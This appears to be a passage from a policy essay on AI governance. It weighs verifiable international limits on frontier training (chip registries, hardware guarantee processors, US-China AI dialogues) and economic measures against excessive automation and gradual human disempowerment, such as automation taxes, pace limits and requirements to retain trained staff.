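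A treaty with verification sets written limits, requires members to declare their facilities, and lets others inspect them. It is the only one of the three that suits cases where each country gains by cheating, but it is also the slowest. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, for example, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

### What inspectors could count

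Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes so much equipment. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 30 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and the grid operator knows who buys the power. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for the same run.

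Inspectors could also track the chips. Only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, and those plants depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. An international body could record each chip at the factory and later check that it was in the data centre its owner had declared.

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at the building that houses them. The same cluster can train a new model, run an old one for customers or forecast the weather. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and few companies or armies would open their software and data to a rival.

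### Guarantees built into chips

Hardware could provide some of this information. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last report in a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, discusses AI chips with an extra "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant case. This processor would produce evidence about how the chip had been used, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. A stricter version would enforce rules, so that the chip could not carry out forbidden computations.

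Neither the Chinese nor the American government would rely on a processor designed only by the other country. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Commercial security designs may also be weak, because chip companies rush products to market and customers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. The competitive pressure that the agreement is meant to relieve could therefore make the hardware used to enforce it less secure.

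One solution is for rival blocs to design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they distrust each other too much for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A flaw planted by one bloc would then not be enough to defeat the system, and a country outside both blocs could trust it as long as the two did not collude. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of a chip's cost, which Aarne and Petrie think buyers could afford.

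The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident representatives of each bloc, random assignment of devices to testing sites and customers, and a very thorough examination of about one device in a thousand. If a violator slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this examination would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be about 10 per cent with 100 devices and 1 per cent with 10. Other layers of inspection would catch some of the rest. The system would be much better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing model theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model and take it elsewhere.

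Chips without the processor would remain a gap. Aarne and Petrie want an international registry of chip plants, important chips and data centres, and they want national intelligence agencies to search for violations as they do for nuclear weapons. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would go undetected, since the most powerful models need far more. They believe that a basic version could grow fairly quickly but that high assurance would take longer, so governments that may want such a treaty in ten years have reason to pay for the engineering now.

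### Why reliance on AI is hard to observe

Small amounts of computing power matter much more in gradual automation. If a ministry's AI system used 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations to decide one benefit claim, a single chip of the kind described above could decide a million claims in 58 days. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, two chips could decide a million claims a year. Satellites would not detect them, and the ministry might rent them from a company with thousands of other customers.

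Even if inspectors found the chips, they would not know whether people had become dependent on AI, because dependence means that people can no longer do the work themselves. Two tax offices may have the same software and the same number of officials, but in one the officials could take over tomorrow, while in the other they have only approved the system's decisions for years. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to interview staff, read files and probably watch the office work with the system switched off.

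European states set a partial precedent for such a visit in the 1970s, when they began inviting foreign observers to large military exercises. But those exercises display an army's strength, while a ministry that failed a switch-off test would show a rival where a cyberattack would do the most damage, so governments would have good reason to refuse the test or rehearse for it. An inspector examining an industry would face the same problem at thousands of firms, many of which treat their use of AI as a trade secret.

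Countries could more easily exchange statistics, such as how many trainees enter a profession or how many offices have a plan for working without AI. These figures would give some warning, but a government that wanted to look resilient could overcount, and other governments would struggle to prove it wrong.

### How far arms control is a precedent

Hendrycks asks nations to cooperate against a common danger. The best-known case of bitter rivals doing so is nuclear arms control, which had several advantages that AI agreements would only partly share.

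| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI development | Reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two superpowers at first, nine nuclear-armed states now | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China | Almost every firm and public body |
| Objects to count | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Advanced chips and large data centres | Few, since the loss is one of skill |
| Visible tests | Nuclear explosions and missile launches | Large training runs, from their power use | None |
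| Daily commercial use | None for the weapons | The same chips and models serve paying customers | Commercial use is itself the cause |

Even with those advantages, agreement was fragile. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

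Biological and chemical weapons may be closer to AI, since both come from knowledge and equipment that ordinary industry also uses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, a member, still ran the military laboratory that leaked anthrax at Sverdlovsk. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who visit commercial plants as well as military sites, so everyday commercial use doesn't rule out verification. But chemical inspectors work from a list of dangerous substances. Negotiators could write a similar list for AI development, with limits on training runs and tests for dangerous abilities. They would find it much harder to write one for gradual automation, because the same software makes an office both efficient and dependent.

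Unequal strength is another obstacle to agreement. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Yet Global Times reported the argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. A limit on AI development raises the same difficulty, because a country that is behind may see the limit as a way to keep it behind.

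### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Governments have so far produced mainly declarations. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should cooperate on its risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China was among about 60 signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. None of these documents provided for inspections or penalties, so they could at most help states that already wanted to cooperate.

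The United States and China have gone a little further on military matters. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. Hendrycks and colleagues had asked nuclear-armed states for a similar declaration, though only two of the nine joined this one. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures. But since both would suffer from an accidental war, even an unverified promise may slightly reduce each country's fear that the other is automating launch decisions.

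In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the planned AI incident channel between the US and China could keep the victim from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the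 two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. A gradual loss of skills would not count under any likely definition.

The governments had planned their next exchange for November. In *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), IANS took this to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China, which took place on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his summary that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

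The reported agreement to keep military AI under human control would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. In the Chinese account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

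It is also unclear how much a person would have to do. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In the first case, AI systems could choose hundreds of targets after a single human decision. Even a commander who confirmed every strike might defer to the AI system. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

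At their meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

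### Whether rivals would agree to slow down

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both asked for more than hotlines. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Companies can admit evaluators without falling far behind a rival, but slowing down would put them at a much greater disadvantage, so it depends on agreement.

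Many specialists doubt that countries will reach an agreement. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. According to VOA, he thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

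A related objection is that an agreement would reward the less scrupulous side. A country with a free press, independent courts and employees who can speak to reporters would find it hard to keep a training project secret. A closed state might manage it, and would gain most while its rivals kept their word. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly ran a biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

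That history is a strong argument against promises that nobody can check, but a weaker one against treaties with inspection. A secret training run is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them, while the laboratory can look like any other. Members could also keep their own research teams and data centres ready to resume quickly if another member cheated. Each member would then gain less from cheating, but would also need less time to break out of the agreement.

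The claim that no agreement is possible is also too broad, because the prospects differ by subject. States that oppose each other on chips can still both want to avoid an accidental war. Chan himself thinks that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to discuss AI risks with China, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a large lead leaves room for caution. The United States and China have already made a start on human control of nuclear weapons and on incident reports. A binding limit on frontier training is much further off, since neither the political will nor the trusted hardware exists.

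American chip restrictions may preserve the lead that makes the United States willing to negotiate, but they also push China to make its own chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A registry that covered only Western plants would miss Chinese-made chips, and an offer of better chips in return for inspections would lose its appeal. For hardware guarantees to support an agreement, China would probably have to help design them while it still stands to gain from access to foreign chips.

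Other countries could also press for an agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use his country's G20 presidency to reach an AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing a report by Politico, adds that he would need the approval of the United States and China. Smaller countries could still agree on common tests and reporting rules, which a developer would have to follow to sell in all of them.

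### Countries that slow automation alone

Agreements could also protect a country that wants to slow the replacement of its workers by AI. Suppose a bookkeeping service costs 100 with human staff and 97 with AI. A law that kept every domestic firm's price at 100 would stop those firms from undercutting one another, but a foreign firm could still charge 97 and take their customers. The country would then lose the work and the skills it wanted to keep.

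A charge of 3 on imported bookkeeping would restore the balance. The European Union similarly charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for carbon emissions. However, an official can weigh a shipment of steel and estimate the emissions per tonne, but cannot reliably tell how many people worked on a set of accounts that arrives over the internet.

A common minimum standard would avoid the need for a border charge. Governments used this reasoning when they founded the International Labour Organization in 1919, arguing that a nation with inhumane working conditions makes it harder for others to improve theirs. Its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and it enforces them mostly through reports and public criticism. A country that gained a large share of the world's office work by automating could probably tolerate the criticism.

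The global minimum tax has a stronger design. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits. If one country charges only 9 per cent, others can collect the remaining 6, so it gains little by undercutting them. The scheme can therefore work even if some countries stay out, but a powerful country can still win an exemption. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted American-owned groups from the main cross-border charges. The tax also relies on accounts that auditors already check, whereas no comparable figure exists for how much human capacity a firm has kept.

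A country can more easily slow automation on its own in work that foreigners cannot easily take over. Hospitals rarely lose patients to another continent, and tax offices have no competitors. If a government keeps more people in those jobs than efficiency requires, taxpayers bear the cost but exporters lose little, so it could start there without an international agreement. Accounting, software and customer service are much more exposed to foreign competition, so a country would find it hardest to slow automation there on its own.

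## Measures aimed at automation itself

An accounting firm could replace 60 of its 80 bookkeepers with AI without breaking any law on AI safety, liability or human oversight. The model has passed its developer's tests, the dismissed staff have no claim for damages if the firm honoured their contracts, and one of the remaining 20 signs the accounts. But the change still makes society slightly more dependent on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing a gradual loss of control must happen downstream, where organisations use AI.

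A government can influence whether a firm replaces employees with AI by making replacement more expensive, forbidding it for certain jobs, slowing it down, giving employees a say, or requiring the firm to keep people who can do the work. It can also let replacement go ahead and share out the gains, which helps the people who lose their jobs but gives the firm no reason to decide differently.

### How far automation has gone

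The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), which draws on a Census Bureau survey. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

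Using AI is also different from replacing people with it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). When AI speeds up one stage of a job, the slower stages may still need as many people as before.

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of jobs. A gap among beginners could still matter a great deal for enfeeblement, because people learn a trade in junior jobs, and a profession that hires few beginners now will be short of experts in twenty years.

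The cause of the gap is disputed. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys on chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Its data end in 2024, before most firms had access to capable AI agents, so they provide little evidence about the effects of those agents.

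Company announcements are weaker evidence, because an executive who has hired too many people has an obvious reason to attribute layoffs to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who cite the case, accept that displacement has not reached the scale at which their model predicts visible harm. They suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, since technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

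### Seven firms and a tax on automation

Their model of excessive automation can also be used to compare remedies. It has *N* identical firms, each with *L* jobs. A firm pays a wage *w* for each job or has AI do it for *c*, and so saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and the cost of fitting AI into the next job rises in proportion to the share already automated, *a*, at a rate *k*. Each automated job costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, which all firms share equally. Owners buy none of the industry's products, so their extra profits do not replace the spending of displaced workers. A firm's profit is

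Π₀ + *L*(*sa* − ℓ*ā* − *ka*²/2),

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and *ā* is the average share of jobs automated across all the firms.

Each firm bears only 1/*N* of the sales lost when it automates a job. It therefore automates until the saving on the next job just covers its own costs, at *a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. Firms that decided jointly would stop earlier, at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. With a tax on each automated job equal to the loss that falls on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), each firm would choose to stop at the joint level.

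Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms. The wage is 100, AI costs 30 and *k* is 100. Workers recover 30 per cent of lost income and spend half their income in the industry. Each automated job therefore saves a firm 70 and costs the industry 35 in sales, of which that firm bears only 5. Each firm then automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although 35 per cent would be best for the firms jointly. At 65 per cent, automation adds 1.6 per job to profits, and workers' average income, including that of people who lose their jobs, is about 55. At 35 per cent, automation would add 6.1 per job, and average income would be about 76.

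A tax of 30 per automated job reduces the share of jobs automated to 35 per cent. But it costs each firm an average of 10.5 per job, counting all its jobs, which is more than the firm gains from restraint, so firms would oppose the tax unless the government returned the money. If the government returned it to firms in equal lump sums, their combined profits would be as high as possible, but displaced workers would receive nothing. Retraining would be a better use of the revenue if it worked. If it raised the share of income that displaced workers recover from 30 to 60 per cent, the loss of sales per job would fall to 20 and the necessary tax to about 17.

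The tax would have to rise as AI improved. When an AI system produces more than the person it replaces, each firm also expects to win customers from its rivals by automating. Those gains cancel out once every firm automates, but the expectation still pushes each firm to automate more.

### Measures that share the gains

Several popular proposals would leave the seven firms' decisions unchanged. A universal basic income, paid to everyone whether employed or not, would raise spending in the industry by the same amount however many jobs a firm automated. A tax on profits would not change the decisions either. If the government takes 30 per cent of a firm's profit, the choice that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes the 70 per cent the firm keeps.

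Giving workers shares in their employers works slightly better, because some of the profit from automation returns to the industry as spending. If workers received a fifth of profits, firms would automate 64.5 per cent of jobs instead of 65, and if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61 per cent. Compulsory severance pay has a much stronger effect, because a firm pays it only when it replaces someone.

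| Measure | Share of jobs each firm automates | Effect on the decision about the next job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | The firm saves 70 and bears 5 of the lost sales |
| Universal basic income | 65% | None |
| Tax of 30% on profits | 65% | None, since gains and losses shrink equally |
| A fifth of profits to workers | 64.5% | The firm bears slightly more of the lost sales |
| Severance pay of 20 per job | 46% | The saving falls to 50 |
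| Tax of 30 per automated job | 35% | The saving falls to 40 |

Public shares in AI profits should be grouped with the profit tax unless the public owner uses its votes to restrain the company. Several such plans are under discussion in the United States. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for his proposed fund of AI shares, while Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. OpenAI has revived Sam Altman's older idea for an "American Equity Fund" that would distribute the gains from owning AI companies.

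Another proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have developers promise to share any profits above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is over a trillion dollars a year, more than any company has ever made in profit. The promise is easier to obtain because it would cost developers nothing now, but it would pay out nothing until a single company passed the threshold.

These plans could prevent much hardship, but they carry a political risk. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its people. If citizens depend on such a state for their income, the state also gains power over them. Norway shows that a rich oil state can remain democratic, but its democratic institutions were decades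 old when it found oil. The comparison is therefore a reason to protect such institutions before the AI profits arrive, rather than to refuse the money.

### When a tax on automation does harm

Workers can also lose from a tax on automation. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which machines do a share *I* of the tasks and people do the rest. Firms can rent as many machines as they like at a fixed world price, and everyone who loses a task finds other work. Competition keeps the price of goods equal to their cost, which is *m* to the power *I* times *W* to the power 1 − *I*, where a task costs *m* if a machine does it and *W* if a person does.

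If machines take over more tasks, costs fall and firms compete for workers until higher wages absorb the saving. For example, if machines cost 20 per cent less than people and their share of tasks rose from 40 to 45 per cent, the formula implies that wages would rise by about 2 per cent. A tax that stopped this change would cost workers that increase. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, automation raises the European Union's output by 12 per cent, so the lost growth could be large.

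The two models differ on what happens to workers displaced by machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that they recover only part of their income, whereas Bastani and colleagues assume that the labour market absorbs them all at a common wage. The supply of machines also matters, because automation lowers wages when Bastani and colleagues hold the stock of capital fixed. Neither set of assumptions is reliable for AI, so a government would do better to track what displaced workers go on to earn than to set a tax rate from theory.

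Other research supports a tax only in some circumstances. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes optimal once office workers start considering a move to manual jobs. In earlier work on robots, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite, Guerreiro and colleagues found that the optimal tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations with automation in mind. Such a tax would suit a temporary loss of earnings better than a loss of skills, because a generation that never learned a trade would not miss it, and dependence on automation could deepen just as the case for the tax disappeared.

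### The tax advantage of software

Many tax systems already encourage automation. If a clerk earns 100 and the employer pays another 25 in payroll tax, the firm saves 15 by switching to software that does the same work for 110, even though the work then uses 10 more of society's resources. Without the payroll tax, the firm would keep the clerk.

According to Bastani and colleagues, Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2020 that American taxes favour capital over labour and have led to too much automation. Correcting this bias is easier to defend than a special tax on AI, because it makes sense even if automation never causes wider harm. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by use, lists several possible corrections, including lower payroll taxes and an end to deductions for investment in automation. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, took this approach by reducing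 a tax credit for investment in automation instead of charging firms for robots.

However, this remedy makes a difference only when people and software cost nearly the same. If AI does the clerk's job for 30, the firm will replace the clerk whether or not it pays payroll tax.

Governments may have to change their taxes in any case. Most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so their revenue falls relative to the economy when income moves from wages to profits. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the European Union's budget deficit would rise by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services kept up with demand. If governments held services at their present level instead, the deficit would fall by 1.5 per cent of output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts that capital taxes will become more important, but stresses that a tax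 on chips and robots would work differently from one on AI software.

### What the tax collector would measure

To tax replacement, officials must know when a firm has replaced someone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory reports would be good enough, since even an imprecise tax would remove much of the loss. Firms could still avoid the tax. A company could dismiss staff one year, blame weak sales, and buy the software the next. A new company that had never employed clerks would have replaced nobody, so the tax would favour it over an older rival that had kept half its staff.

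The alternative is to tax AI use directly, for instance by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. *Position* rates a levy on automation as hard to audit, and a tax on arithmetic operations as easy to audit but a greater risk to innovation. A tax on use would also apply equally to a doctor who has AI check a diagnosis and a clinic that uses AI instead of a doctor.

Such a tax might also be too small to matter, because a percentage tax on AI use discourages replacement less as AI gets cheaper. In the example of the seven firms, a 100 per cent tax on AI that costs 30 adds the necessary 30 per job. If the cost of AI fell to 3, the same rate would add only 3, while the firm would save 97 before tax by replacing someone.

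Defining AI is a further difficulty. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, observes that people stop calling a technique AI once they are used to it, and advises lawmakers to write rules for algorithms of every kind. That would prevent arguments over whether a program is intelligent enough to tax, but it could also cover ordinary spreadsheets. A government could avoid defining AI by taxing firms that have few employees relative to their sales, but this would also tax oil traders and landlords, who never employed many people.

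Faivre and Cen give practical reasons to use taxes despite these problems. Governments already have tax inspectors, and firms already know how to file returns. In the United States, Congress can pass many tax measures by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Virginia has already approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, which meters record precisely. But such a tax has little connection with how many people the data centres' customers dismiss, so it is much better suited to addressing strain on the power grid than to addressing dependence.

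All these taxes could also drive work to other countries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges to address this.

### Reserved jobs, slower change and consent

A law that reserves a job for people removes the incentive to automate it for all competitors at the same time, without requiring anyone to calculate the harm from automation. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its petrol stations still employ attendants. The ban shows that such a rule can last for generations when customers cannot easily take their business elsewhere, but also that it can preserve a job whose skills few people would call essential. A legislature that wanted to limit dependence on automation would have to choose work that society could not quickly relearn, such as running a power grid or diagnosing disease, and resist requests from every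 other trade for the same protection.

Limits on speed are more flexible. If a law let each of the seven firms automate no more than 5 per cent of its original jobs a year, they would take at least 13 years to reach 65 per cent. The same number of jobs would eventually be automated, but schools would have time to adjust, some staff would retire instead of losing their jobs, and the government could stop the process if services began to fail. The government could also auction a fixed number of permits to automate jobs each year, as some governments do for carbon emissions. The firms with the most to gain would buy them, and officials would have to choose a safe pace but not set a price.

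Byrd thinks regulation and a pause in development would each probably help against job losses and licensing would help less, although he warns readers not to take his ratings too seriously. His general objection to licences and moratoriums is that bad actors can ignore them. This objection is weaker for limits on replacing staff, because officials can find most employers and inspect their payrolls.

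Requiring workers' consent to automation puts the decision closer to people who understand the work. After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a six-year contract that kept a ban on fully automated terminals. They had unusual bargaining power because ships cannot easily avoid a whole coast. German works councils, which represent a company's staff, can usually force an employer to compensate people who lose their jobs in a large restructuring, but they cannot veto the cuts.

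If employees can refuse, the firm has to pay them enough to agree, and the payment works like the severance pay in the table. The price they accept will reflect their own losses but not those of patients, customers or future trainees, who take no part in the negotiation. For example, staff near retirement might accept a generous offer even if it ends their profession.

### Keeping the ability to work without AI

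A requirement to keep some human capacity directly addresses dependence on automation and can leave most automation in place. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Officers still use satellites every day. The navy still had people who could teach the older method, which made it much easier to bring back than if they had all retired.

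A similar rule might require firms to keep one trained employee for every ten jobs they automate, with enough manual work for that employee to stay in practice. In the example of the seven firms, if these employees only repeated work that AI had already done, they would add 10 to the cost of each automated job, and the share of jobs automated would fall from 65 to about 55 per cent. The rule would weaken the incentive to automate somewhat, as a small tax would, and the money would pay for the capacity society wants to keep.

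Domestic inspectors could check the arrangement with switch-off tests, which governments would probably not let foreign inspectors run. The rule would be expensive for small businesses and unnecessary for many others, since a film-recommendation service can fail for a week without much harm. A government could begin with hospitals, banks, utilities and its own offices. Even there, the rule would protect only known tasks, and it could not supply people trained for work that has only ever existed with AI.

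### Competition among systems that work as intended

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that such measures would be needed even if AI systems were safe. He reasons that systems that do exactly what their owners want still give those owners an advantage over rivals, so the pressure to adopt them continues. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, addresses a different problem.

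He supports this with an older puzzle. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a century. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, but most people still work far longer. If two equal firms double their productivity, and one halves its hours while the other doubles its output, the second firm's market share rises from a half to two-thirds. If both double their output, each keeps half the market and their workers gain no leisure.

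The argument depends on the extra market share being worth more than the cost of the extra hours, which Dasdan assumes from firms' past behavior. He also holds the industry's total profit fixed and leaves out customers, who gain when output rises and prices fall. People may work longer than Keynes expected partly because they want what the extra work buys. The paper gives good reason to expect competition to survive the arrival of safe AI, but it does not prove that the result must be worse for everyone.

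Dasdan's evidence from Europe gives more reason for hope than he suggests. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800. He emphasises that European hours have stopped falling since the 1980s and that exceptions have weakened some of the laws. Part of the gap also exists because many Germans work part-time. But such a large gap, lasting for decades, suggests that laws and unions can hold back competitive pressure for a long time, even in countries that trade with less regulated ones.

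### Stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues propose the broadest set of measures. They would limit AI autonomy in some fields, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues progressively, using part of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Such a subsidy would discourage automation as a tax does, but taxpayers would have to fund it. If the government paid 30 towards each job that a person kept, the seven firms would again automate 35 per cent of their jobs.

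They also propose measuring how much influence people still have. Statisticians would report AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. These figures could trigger a limit on the speed of adoption before anything had visibly gone wrong, although companies might report unreliably if the figures led to new restrictions.

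Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would hold for long. Firms gain more by evading a rule when it sacrifices more value. If only some countries accept the sacrifice, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps" while researchers look for ways to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working in people's interests. They admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society.

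*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, much of the feared automation will never happen, and the cost of preparing for it would depend on the measure. A tax on each replaced job would raise little money and do little damage, because there would be few replacements to tax. Reserved jobs would keep costing money every year, as New Jersey's petrol attendants do. A rule that requires one trained employee for every ten automated jobs would cost less if firms automated less, so a government unsure about the future of AI could adopt it early without betting heavily on either outcome.
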